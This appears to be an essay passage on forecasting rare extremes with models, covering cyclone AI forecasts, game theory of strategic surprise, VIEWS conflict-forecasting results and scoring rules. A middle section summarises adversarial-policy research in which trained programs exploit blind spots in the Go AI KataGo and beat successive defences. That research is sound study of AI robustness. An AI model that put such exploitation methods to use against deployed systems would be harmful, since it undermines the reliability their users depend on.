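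Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September, DeepMind's model beat the Hurricane Center's official forecasts of a storm's position by as much as 30 per cent five days ahead, but only matched them on strength. A system that combines several models and corrects their known biases did best on strength.

These successes do not contradict the cyclone-removal experiment, because DeepMind did not withhold the strong storms. It trained the model on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones as well as on global weather. Melissa was extreme, but Hurricane Patricia had produced stronger winds in the eastern Pacific in 2015. The storm records also help explain why the model can forecast strength well even though Chalumeau and colleagues found the winds on FGN's weather maps too weak. The cyclone model learns to predict measured storm strength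 directly, so it does not have to estimate it from a coarse map.

ECMWF's own AI model had much more trouble. According to Lowry, it did worse on strength than a forecast based only on the historical average, but a simple correction cut the model's error to about a third in tests on the 2025 season. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently tend to underestimate cyclone strength. Systematic errors of this kind are fairly easy to fix when there are many strong storms to measure them against.

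A model can generate many scenarios and still miss the worst case if their spread is too narrow. DeepMind now produces 1,000 scenarios per cyclone to capture rare but dangerous ones. Its next model slightly improved the average forecasts of position and strength, but *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that the spread of its scenarios for strength was too narrow more often than its predecessor's, possibly because the larger model had fitted the storm records too closely.

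### From storms to wars

A model can learn from storms in another ocean only if they work in the same way. A forecaster worried about a war larger than the Second World War has no comparable wars from elsewhere to train a model on, because the record already covers the whole world. The nearest substitutes are smaller wars between states, civil wars and wars of earlier centuries.

Civil wars may resemble the winter storms, which reached the right pressures by a different mechanism. In the escalation data, the deadlier civil wars tended to wind down, while interstate wars did not. A model trained mostly on civil wars could learn this slowing and apply it to a war between great powers, so that its forecasts level off as the cyclone forecasts did. The evidence on interstate wars is thin, so the two kinds of war may be more alike than they look, but a forecaster can't assume that they are.

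HRES can extrapolate without examples because its equations hold even on a day hotter than any on record. No one has equations that good for how governments respond to heavy losses or when their allies join in. Clauset and colleagues' simulation of escalation is perhaps the closest, since it can produce a war larger than any in the data. But its escalation ratios come from past wars and might not apply to a war larger than any of those.

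War also differs from weather in that the inputs before a great war may look fairly ordinary. A cyclone about to become exceptional is usually already strong, and the network receives its current pressure as an input. Serious Balkan crises in 1908 and 1912 did not lead to a general European war, but one in 1914 did. Chang and Sapsis's theorem assumes that the inputs determine the outcome, so it describes this situation poorly. If similar crises can end in no war or in a world war, even a perfect model could only assign a probability to each outcome.

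Standard scores probably fail for conflict models too, because a model could do well on the many peaceful months and still be unable to predict a very large war.

Researchers could run a version of the cyclone experiment on conflict data. They could remove the deadliest wars in one region from the training data, retrain the model and test whether it had learned enough about escalation from the other regions to forecast those wars. The experiment could reveal much less about world wars because there are so few to test on. Sun and colleagues had 20 Category 5 storms from six years, while the interstate war data contain only one war with more than ten million battle deaths in 181 years.

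## Why opponents act in ways the record does not show

An enemy may choose an action because the other side doesn't expect it, whereas a storm is unaffected by forecasts. CSET includes "What will the enemy do?" among the questions that nobody can answer with complete certainty. An enemy's choices also shape the record that a model learns from, because the record leaves out whatever the enemy has so far held back.

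### The worse road

Edward Luttwak's *Strategy* (2002) argues that a paradoxical logic runs through all of strategy. For example, an army must choose between a good road and a bad one. Nobody would take the bad road in peacetime, but in war the defender also knows which road is better and will block it, as Reason's review, *The Paradoxes of War*, explains. Luttwak concludes that the bad road can be a good choice for this reason, according to the magazine Hungarian Conservative.

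An army that seeks surprise by attacking at night, in bad weather or without full preparation gives up some of its fighting power.

Suppose that a defender can guard only one of two roads. An attack along the good road succeeds 90 per cent of the time if the defender leaves it open and 30 per cent if the defender guards it. For the bad road, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. If the defender always guards the good road, the attacker should take the bad one. If the defender then switches to always guarding the bad road, the attacker should go back to the good one.

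The only stable solution is for both sides to choose at random. The defender guards the good road 70 per cent of the time, which gives the attacker a 48 per cent chance of success on either road. The attacker takes the bad road 60 per cent of the time, so the defender gains nothing by favouring either road.

A model trained on hundreds of these attacks would correctly learn that 60 per cent of them come by the bad road. It could not do better, because the attacker chooses the road at random with those odds. But a defender who took this as a prediction and always guarded the bad road would raise the attacker's chance of success from 48 to 90 per cent as soon as the attacker noticed.

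### Saving a surprise for high stakes

An opponent may also hold back a surprise for years. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) considers cracked codes, spies, double agents and new weapons. Using any of these risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion.

A note in the article illustrates the choice with the results of a dice game. The results match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and the player can stop after any roll and collect $3 per pip. A player who always stops after the first roll makes $7 on average. The best policy is to stop at three or higher, which collects $13.50 on average and takes an average of 1.5 rolls, for a profit of $8.25. Waiting for a six collects $18 but takes six rolls on average, for a loss of $3.

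Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to cyberattacks, where the resource might be a software flaw that the target hasn't found. Each year the attacker sees the current stakes, s. The attacker knows how often stakes of each size occur but not when they will. The resource survives the year with probability P if the attacker leaves it unused and with probability S if the attacker uses it. A gain next year is worth w times the same gain now. If the attacker uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, its value is

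V = Pr(s ≥ T) · (G(T) + wSV) + Pr(s < T) · wPV

G(T) is the average stakes when the attacker uses the resource. The first term covers those uses, and the second covers the years of waiting.

In a simple case, the resource works only once (S = 0), never becomes obsolete while unused (P = 1), and w is 0.9. Solving for V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) · G(T) / (0.1 + 0.9 · Pr(s ≥ T))

If a die sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, the resource is worth 4.55 with a threshold of 4, 4.58 with a threshold of 5, and 4.00 with a threshold of 6, so the attacker should strike at 5 or 6. Axelrod and Iliev also consider a die whose faces are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The resource is then worth 20.0 if the attacker strikes at 16 or above and 21.3 if it waits for the 32, so it should wait for the 32. This doubles the average wait from three years to six.

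We can extend this to a power law. At the best threshold the attacker is indifferent between striking now, which gains T, and keeping the resource, which is worth 0.9V. If the smallest stakes are 1 and the tail exponent is a, then Pr(s ≥ T) is T^(−a) and G(T) is aT/(a − 1). Setting T equal to 0.9V and simplifying gives

T^a = 9/(a − 1)

| Tail exponent of the stakes, a | Best threshold, T | Years in which stakes reach it | Share of all stakes that fall in those years |
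|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 | 1 in 9 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 6.9 | 1 in 18 | 38% |
| 1.1 | 60 | 1 in 90 | 66% |

If the stakes followed a light-tailed exponential distribution instead, they would reach the threshold about once every five years. As *a* approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit. When *a* is 1 or less, the average stakes are infinite and the attacker would always do better to keep waiting. Real stakes have some upper limit, so a real attacker would eventually strike, but the timing could depend heavily on that limit.

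We don't know which row of the table, if any, applies to war. The studies of conflict described earlier measured deaths and the gaps between disputes, not the stakes as governments saw them.

### What quiet years can't show

Suppose the attacker follows the best policy and a model learns from ten years of the attacker's conduct. The chance that the attacker never uses the resource in that time is 56 per cent if a is 1.5 and 89 per cent if a is 1.1. When the attacker never uses it, every case in the record ends in restraint, so the model cannot learn that restraint depends on the stakes.

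Watching the attacker more closely would not help, because even a million observations from years when the stakes stayed below the threshold would all show the same behavior and give no evidence of conduct above it. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their own vulnerability by what they see when stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may already have the means to attack and be waiting for higher stakes.

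Axelrod suggests that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes become large. He also suggests that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. One plausible reason is that a defender who sees more of an opponent's routine relies on it more, which makes breaking the routine more valuable to the opponent.

Double agents are the clearest of his historical examples. During the Second World War, British intelligence controlled German spies in Britain and had them send enough accurate information to keep Germany's trust. In 1944 the British used them to mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade France. A model that rated the agents on their past accuracy would have rated them highly reliable just when they did the most damage.

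Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute the claim that Britain let German bombers destroy Coventry in 1940 to avoid revealing that it could read German codes.

Governments don't always wait as long as the model recommends. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, abruptly stopped exporting them, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China. Axelrod and Iliev argue that China used a powerful resource too early, on a fairly small dispute. That looks less certain now, because China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and still gained considerable leverage over the United States. But the case shows that an opponent may reveal a resource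 at moderate stakes, which gives a machine-learning model at least one example to learn from.

### Adversarial players in Go

Experiments with the board game Go show what can happen when an opponent looks for situations that a trained system handles badly. Players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it examines possible future positions, and the number it examines, called visits, measures how much it searches.

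Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary.

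The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo used ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture.

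The adversary played Go poorly and lost to human amateurs. Like the bad road, its strategy was good only because the other side had not guarded against it. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The weakness extended to two other superhuman programs. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

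### Attempts to defend the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained these rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer KataGo that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, the adversary won 47 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

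Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a strong Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to recognise. All the defended programs still lost many games to newly trained adversaries.

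| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 to 27 per cent when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained from an earlier starting point, beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. But Tseng and colleagues also found a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, that won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

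The network type apparently isn't the cause, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely one. A program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side is likely to create the positions that would expose them. This would explain why the training games lacked such positions, but not why KataGo kept losing after it had trained on many examples. The new attacks used rings of slightly different shapes. Human players find these differences trivial, but KataGo's defence against one shape often failed against another.

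Defending against a fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. But each defence worked mainly against attacks KataGo had already encountered.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined convolutional and transformer layers and cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They measured this on 24 existing games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so a new adversary trained against the combined network might do much better.

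Training against a variety of opponents may help more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in another two-player setting, methods that trained against a changing collection of opponents generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained alone. Even so, every finished player eventually lost more than half its games to an adversary trained against it.

A wartime opponent would usually have a harder task than these adversaries, which could play as many games as they needed against an exact copy of their target. Few enemies could do that with a military model, and people die and equipment is lost when an experiment fails in war. But an enemy might steal a model or buy the same commercial one. Wang and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could develop a strategy against an open-source system and then use it on a secret one, and the transfer to other Go programs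 shows that this is possible.

### Opponents who adapt to the model

An opponent who knows how a model works can change their behaviour as soon as the defender starts relying on the model. If the defender uses the model's predictions to place guards on the good road, the attackers move to the bad one. When the developer retrains the model on the new attacks, the defender moves the guards to the bad road and the attackers return to the good one. Each version of the model can fit its training data well and still be wrong by the time the defender uses it. Warbird Forum's *The paradoxical logic of strategy* quotes Luttwak making a similar argument, that a course of action in strategy tends to evolve into its opposite. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a defence while the opponent is still learning how to exploit it, though they did not test this.

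Better defence can also change when an attack comes. In the simple version of the timing model with a = 1.5, the attacker struck only when the stakes reached 6.9, which happened in about one year in 18. If the defender starts searching for software flaws, so that an unused one has a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, the best threshold falls to 1.4, and the stakes reach it in 61 per cent of years. A model trained on the earlier years would predict restraint, even though the attacker now has a stronger reason to strike early.

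The defender may still be better off, because the attack comes sooner but at lower stakes, about 4 on average instead of about 21. Axelrod and Iliev expect the growing trade in undiscovered software flaws to make attacks come sooner too, because it makes other people more likely to find a given flaw before its owner uses it.

A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asks whether two rational sides could reason their way into a war that neither wants. Each side fears that the other will attack, then fears that the other will attack first out of the same fear. Through this "multiplier" effect, a small initial probability of attack may grow. If a government learned that its rival's model showed a rising risk of war, it might expect the rival to strike early and decide to strike first. Past crises in which neither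 side relied on such models would be a poor guide to this danger.

### How much of an opponent's behaviour is predictable

Opponents can't always act unexpectedly. An armoured division needs fuel, ammunition and bridges that can carry its tanks, and mountains or mud may leave it only a few routes. Soldiers fight the way they have trained, and a commander who abandons doctrine may confuse his own side as much as the enemy. Surprise reduces fighting power, so an army that always chose the unexpected option would be much weaker than one that mostly did the sensible thing. Raven Sentry, an American system for forecasting insurgent attacks in Afghanistan, relied on such regularities.

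In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), of the US Army War College, borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. He expects machines eventually to handle most of the puzzles about where enemy forces are and how strong they are. He treats the enemy's intent as a mystery and leaves soldiers to generate and test hypotheses about it.

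Real opponents may also miss weaknesses that exist. KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses until they trained a program to look for them.

In Axelrod's model, anyone who knew the stakes and the threshold could predict exactly when the attacker would strike, even if no such attack had ever happened. A chapter on game theory in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) takes this approach to national security. It assumes that people do what they believe, perhaps mistakenly, is in their best interest, so an analyst can reason from an opponent's interests to its likely choice without a past example. But the analyst has to know how the opponent sees the stakes and which options it has, and opponents work to conceal options such as a secret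 weapon or a double agent.

The value of the predictable part depends on what the forecast is for. In the timing model with an a of 1.5, a forecaster who always predicted restraint would be right in 17 years out of 18, but the remaining years would contain 38 per cent of everything at stake. That record would be good enough for planning routine patrols and deliveries, where an occasional error does little harm, but a poor basis for deciding whether to leave a border undefended.

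## How well conflict forecasts catch outbreaks and large wars

Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala run VIEWS, which is probably the best-documented conflict forecasting system. It publishes its forecasts in advance, so anyone can check them against what happened.

### VIEWS and its inputs

For each of the next 36 months, VIEWS forecasts how many people will die in fighting that involves a state. It covers every country, as well as 13,110 grid cells in Africa and the Middle East. Each cell is half a degree wide, or about 55 by 55 kilometres at the equator. The data on deaths come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Hegre and colleagues report that 87 per cent of country-months and 99 per cent of cell-months have no deaths.

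The system combines several machine learning models. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) lists the inputs that the VIEWS team supplies to other researchers: past violence, geography, natural resources, population, climate, vegetation and some economic data. Past violence contributes most to the forecasts because it is often the only input that is detailed and changes from month to month. A country's income and terrain barely change within a year, so they can help show where a war is likely but contain little information about when it will start.

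### The 2023/24 challenge

In April 2023 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to forecast the same deaths, and 13 teams submitted 24 entries. Each entry had to forecast every year from 2018 to 2023 using only data up to the previous October, and also the real future, from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. For each place and month, a team submitted up to 1,000 draws from its forecast distribution.

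The main score was the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, y is the actual number, and the term in square brackets is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the absolute error. Hegre and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 90 per cent chance of no deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 101. Its score is 0.1² × 101, or 1.01, if nobody dies, and 0.9² × 101, or 81.81, if 101 people die.

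The team compared the entries with very simple benchmarks. One always forecasts zero deaths. Another repeats the last month on record, with some random variation. A third, called Conflictology, treats the death counts from each of the past 12 months as equally likely. For countries from 2018 to 2023, Conflictology had an average CRPS of 49, against 57 for always forecasting zero and 158 for repeating the last month.

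The end of a war can cause as large a forecast error as the start of one. The forecast that repeated the last month's deaths did so badly mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679. Its data ended in October 2022, shortly before a truce ended the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, so it probably projected October's deaths through all of 2023.

The sophisticated entries did not clearly beat the Conflictology benchmark at forecasting events that had not yet happened. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that, as of February 2025, the benchmark led the rankings for both countries and grid cells, ahead of random forests, transformers and Markov models, some of which used news reports or hundreds of other inputs. This interim result covered a few months. Mittermaier and colleagues later reported that their models had finished first among the entries for grid cells, but that ranking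 doesn't show whether they beat the benchmark.

The first VIEWS competition had a similar result. Contestants predicted the change in deaths, and most of their models did worse on common measures than a forecast of no change.

### Continuing wars and outbreaks

The yearly scores give a rough measure of how well past violence predicts future violence. The CRPS of the all-zero forecast equals the average number of deaths. The table shows what percentage of that error Conflictology removes on countries and Mittermaier and colleagues' main model removes on grid cells. The percentages can be compared within each column but not between columns, because the two columns come from different maps.

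| Year | Average deaths per country-month | Error removed by Conflictology, countries | Error removed by tree ensemble, grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 40% | 10% |
| 2019 | 23 | 60% | 12% |
| 2020 | 32 | 33% | 11% |
| 2021 | 87 | 12% | 2% |
| 2022 | 121 | −3% | 1% |
| 2023 | 54 | 6% | 4% |

In 2019, when most violence came from wars already under way, a forecast based on the previous year's deaths had 60 per cent less error than a forecast of no deaths anywhere. In 2022, the deadliest year in the table, it did slightly worse than the all-zero forecast. Nine of the all-zero forecast's ten largest errors were in Ethiopia and Ukraine.

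The worst months in Ethiopia and Ukraine were escalations of existing conflicts. Ethiopia's government had been fighting in Tigray since 2020, and Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014. A model that only had to predict whether violence would occur would have scored well on both. But a model could have correctly predicted that there would be deaths in Ukraine in March 2022 and still been wrong about their number by a huge factor.

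Outbreaks in peaceful places are hard to predict for a different reason, which is that quiet usually continues. In *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026) measured how often 86 countries with a record of conflict moved between fighting and peace, counting any month with deaths as violent. After two violent months in a row, the chance of a third was 72 per cent on average. After two quiet months in a row, the chance of deaths in the next was 10.5 per cent. A forecaster who always predicted no change would be right 72 per cent of the time in the first case and 89.5 per cent in the second, but would miss every outbreak.

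Deaths are much more likely to resume after a lull than after a longer peace. When a quiet month came straight after a violent one, the chance that deaths resumed in the next month was 35 per cent. A model can do well on such cases because the armed groups, weapons and grievances are still there, and recent violence is a sign of them even if no dataset measures them directly. Before a first outbreak, a model has no such sign.

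Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, marked out "active zones", groups of nearby map cells with deaths in the past 12 months. About 90 per cent of deaths in the following six months occurred inside these zones. No model that uses only past deaths could have predicted the rest. Schincariol found that predicting zero deaths outside the zones gave the best error score, even though such a forecast misses every outbreak there.

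After the first competition, PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* reported that a decade of work had greatly improved forecasts of continuing conflict and continuing peace, but that even sophisticated models still predicted changes in the number of deaths poorly.

### Tree ensembles that forecast a whole distribution

Mittermaier and colleagues divide the problem into two steps. One set of decision trees estimates the probability that anyone will die in a cell in a given month. A second set, trained only on cells where people died, estimates the distribution of deaths if there are any. If the first step gives a probability of 3 per cent, 30 of the 1,000 draws come from the second step and the other 970 are zeros.

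The most likely number of deaths is zero in all but the highest-intensity forecasts. In the rest, a higher risk appears as a larger share of draws above zero. This is much more informative than a single forecast of zero, but the warnings can still be very faint. In one cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, more than 99 per cent of the draws were zero, yet a significant number of people died. The model was better at predicting where people would die than when.

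The model's average lead over the best benchmark is only 0.007 in CRPS, so Mittermaier and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether it was meaningful. They created artificial forecasts and moved some of the correct warnings to the wrong cells. For every 10 per cent of warnings they moved, the CRPS rose by 0.018 to 0.027. The model's lead is therefore equivalent to placing roughly 3 or 4 per cent more of the warnings correctly, which seems a real improvement. But the simulated deaths came only from cell-months with fewer than 1,000 deaths, so the simulation can't show whether the model is any better on the largest events.

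The far tail of these forecasts also depends on the distribution assumed in advance for the number of deaths. In three quarters of the main models, tuning selected a method that assumes a lognormal distribution, which gives the very largest events less probability than a power law would. A forecast with only 1,000 draws also can't reliably represent a risk of one in 10,000.

### Matching the shapes of past conflicts

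Schincariol's method, ShapeFinder, uses only past deaths. It treats the last 12 months in an active zone as a three-dimensional shape, with longitude, latitude and time as its axes, and searches the record since 1989 for similar shapes. It measures similarity with the same heap-of-sand distance as Chang and Sapsis. It then groups the outcomes that followed the matches and forecasts the average of the largest group.

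Across four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023, ShapeFinder had a smaller squared error than VIEWS in 62 per cent of about 6,000 comparisons, though often by a little. On the border of Kenya and Somalia in early 2023, seven cells had more than seven deaths, while ShapeFinder predicted eight such cells and VIEWS predicted 19. VIEWS was at some disadvantage in this test because its developers optimise it for forecasts up to 36 months ahead.

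Most of ShapeFinder's gain over VIEWS came from zones where VIEWS had predicted too many deaths. Where the next six months brought more than three times as many deaths as the previous 12 months, both systems predicted far too few, by similar amounts. ShapeFinder's last step may add to this problem. If nine of ten similar conflicts died down and one turned into a major war, the forecast is the average of the nine. Schincariol chose this step partly to stop rare extreme outcomes from dominating the forecast. That is sensible for an average month, but it discards the case that matters most for early warning.

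### A better average score and the fall of Goma

Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, report much larger gains over VIEWS. They tested a compact neural network on the 12 months from August 2024 to July 2025. R² measures how well the forecasts fit the actual deaths, with 1 being a perfect fit. Across grid cells, the network's R² averaged 0.58, against 0.17 for VIEWS. For countries, the network's R² was 0.96 one month ahead and 0.90 12 months ahead.

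An R² across countries mostly measures how well a model predicts the size of the largest wars, which were already under way. Ukraine had 57,166 deaths in the test period, more than three times as many as any other country. The comparison may also favor the new model because its target included attacks on civilians and fighting between non-state groups, which VIEWS's standard forecasts leave out.

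In most months, DynAttn's typical error on grid cells was well below that of VIEWS. But both had a root mean squared error of about 27 deaths per cell in the sixth month, January 2025, and about 50 in the seventh, February. With 13,110 cells, a model would get errors of that size by missing about 3,100 deaths in a single cell in January and 5,700 in February. These add up to about 8,800, and the deadliest cell of the year, on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda, had 8,814 deaths. M23 rebels captured the city of Goma, on that border, during those two months. It therefore seems that nearly all the error in those months came from one battle, and that DynAttn, despite its much better average score, forecast it no better than VIEWS.

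### Intervals with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction builds an interval around a forecast from the size of the model's errors on past cases it was not trained on. If 90 per cent of those errors were below 50 deaths, an interval of 50 deaths either side of the next forecast should contain the true number about 90 per cent of the time. This holds for any model, as long as the new case comes from the same process as the old ones.

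The guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose 87 of 100 country-months have no deaths. Intervals that covered all 87 quiet months but only three of the 13 violent ones would still meet a 90 per cent target. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* proposes sorting past cases into bins by number of deaths, applying the method to each bin separately and combining the results. The hit rate then holds within each bin, but the intervals are wider.

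This solves the problem for fairly common sizes of violence. The bin for the largest events will always have few cases, and the same imbalance can recur inside it. A 99 per cent guarantee requires at least 99 past cases in the bin.

Basarkar and colleagues apply the idea to sequences of peaceful and violent months instead of death counts. They gave the method data up to December 2024 and tested it on the following months. Its hit rates came close to their targets, but its predictions were vague. Six months can have 64 possible patterns of peace and violence, and in their simulations a set with a target hit rate of 95 per cent contained about 50 of them.

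The method used by Basarkar and colleagues also fails for countries that have always been at peace, because it works by rearranging a country's past changes between peace and violence. Sweden had no such changes in 420 peaceful months, yet the method produced a set full of sequences with violence, and the set looked much the same when the method used only six months of Swedish data. The researchers therefore left out more than half of the world's countries, including most of those where an outbreak would be most surprising.

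### How scores treat the largest wars

A forecaster can get a low average error by predicting little or no violence. When forecasts are scored by absolute error, the best single forecast is the median, which is zero whenever the chance of violence is below one half. In three of the six years from 2018 to 2023, forecasting zero for every grid cell gave a lower average absolute error than using the most likely values from Mittermaier and colleagues' model.

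The CRPS is fairer because it is a proper score: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But it gives little reward for correctly warning of a rare event. Suppose that s people will die with probability p, and nobody otherwise. A forecaster who reports exactly that has an expected CRPS of p(1 − p)s, while one who always forecasts zero has ps. The correct forecast therefore reduces the expected error by only a fraction p, which is 1 per cent if the true risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent.

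The 1 per cent gain for 2022 in the yearly table could therefore mean that the model was poor, but a perfect model would also gain about that much if the year's deaths came mostly from events that had really been unlikely. We can't tell which from the score. For Mittermaier and colleagues' model, the correlation between the yearly CRPS and the number of deaths that year was 0.99998, so the score mostly reflects how violent the year was.

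Judging forecasters only on disasters, because those are the cases that matter, creates the forecaster's dilemma, which came up earlier with record heat. We can extend Hegre and colleagues' example by supposing that 101 people die in one month out of ten and nobody dies in the others, with no way to tell the months apart in advance.

| Forecast made every month | CRPS in a quiet month | CRPS in a violent month | Average over all months |
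|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths | 0 | 101 | 10.1 |
| 10% chance of 101 deaths | 1.01 | 81.81 | 9.1 |
| 50% chance of 120 deaths | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 101 deaths for certain | 101 | 0 | 90.9 |

The correct forecast of a 10 per cent chance scores best over all months. In the violent months alone, it scores much worse than the forecast that exaggerates the risk fivefold, and predicting a massacre every month earns a perfect score. A government that promoted analysts for their scores in violent months would therefore favour those who exaggerate the risk.

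Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their model against five benchmarks in each country, and it came fifth on average by CRPS. About half the countries had no violence, and in those the all-zero forecast scored better because the model always gives violence a small probability. When they kept only the countries and years with violence, the model came first. They regard the second ranking as more relevant, but selecting cases this way favours any model that gives more probability to violence. The model's better overall CRPS is stronger evidence that it is good, because that score includes cases without violence.

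One solution is to score every month but calculate the CRPS integral only above 1,000 deaths. A forecaster then loses points both for failing to warn of a large war and for warning of one that doesn't come. The score remains proper, but it depends on very few events.

The challenge's two secondary scores also measure forecasts of extreme death tolls poorly. One, a version of the log score, depends on the probability a forecast gave to the correct range of deaths, and the highest range includes everything above 1,000. A forecaster who expected 1,500 deaths would get the same credit as one who expected 150,000. The other score uses only the middle 90 per cent of the forecast, so a team gets no credit for including a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. Hegre and colleagues chose 90 per cent because, in their simulations, 1,000 draws were too few to estimate wider intervals reliably.

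### Raven Sentry and the invasion of Ukraine

The military and commercial systems with the most striking reputations are much less well documented than VIEWS. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two of them in one sentence as evidence of what AI could do for geopolitical forecasting, relying on news stories from The Economist and the Associated Press.

Thomas Spahr, a US Army colonel who worked on Raven Sentry, has reported that it predicted Taliban attacks with about 70 per cent accuracy, roughly matching human analysts but working much faster. His account is plausible because the Taliban attacked often and tended to choose similar targets and conditions. But one accuracy figure is not enough to judge a warning system. If it means that 70 per cent of the warnings came true, we would still need to know how many attacks came without a warning, and how often a simple rule based on the season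 and past attacks would have been right. Even a complete success would only show that the system could predict frequent attacks in a war that was already nearly two decades old.

The second case is Rhombus Power, an American company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If it did, that would matter far more to the argument about rare events than the first case, because this was the largest war in Europe since 1945. But the evidence is weaker. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the predictions "reportedly accurate". To check the claim, an outsider would need the dated forecast, the probability it gave, and every other forecast the system made in the same period. Without those other forecasts, we can't tell whether the system also predicted many invasions that never happened. American and British officials were also warning publicly of an invasion before it began, so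 even a correct prediction might not show that the AI had found anything new.

### The dispute over single-number forecasts

Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo object to forecasting heavy-tailed quantities with a single number. They made this argument about COVID-19 in 2020, after the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two colleagues wrote that forecasts of the pandemic had failed. Taleb and his co-authors replied that single-number forecasts of such a quantity were never informative, so their failure was no reason to worry less. They argued that people should base precautions on how bad the extreme outcomes could be.

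In the running example, half of all wars kill fewer than 4,000 people, but the mean death toll is about 2.8 million. A forecaster could defend either number as a prediction for the next war's death toll, but neither is what a government needs to know. A track record doesn't help much either, because a forecaster who always predicted 4,000 would look reasonable for decades and then be wrong by a factor of thousands.

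Ioannidis and his colleagues largely agreed that forecasters should model the whole distribution, but they put more weight on continually checking models against results and on the harm that drastic precautions can do. Conflict forecasters have also moved towards modelling the whole distribution, as the second VIEWS challenge shows. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction* points out that the best single-number forecast for a peaceful country is usually zero deaths, even when the chance of more than 1,000 is alarmingly high.

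Single-number forecasts are still useful for many decisions. An aid agency can work with an estimate of how many people a continuing war will kill or displace next month, as long as the estimate is usually about right. Existing systems are best at this kind of forecast.

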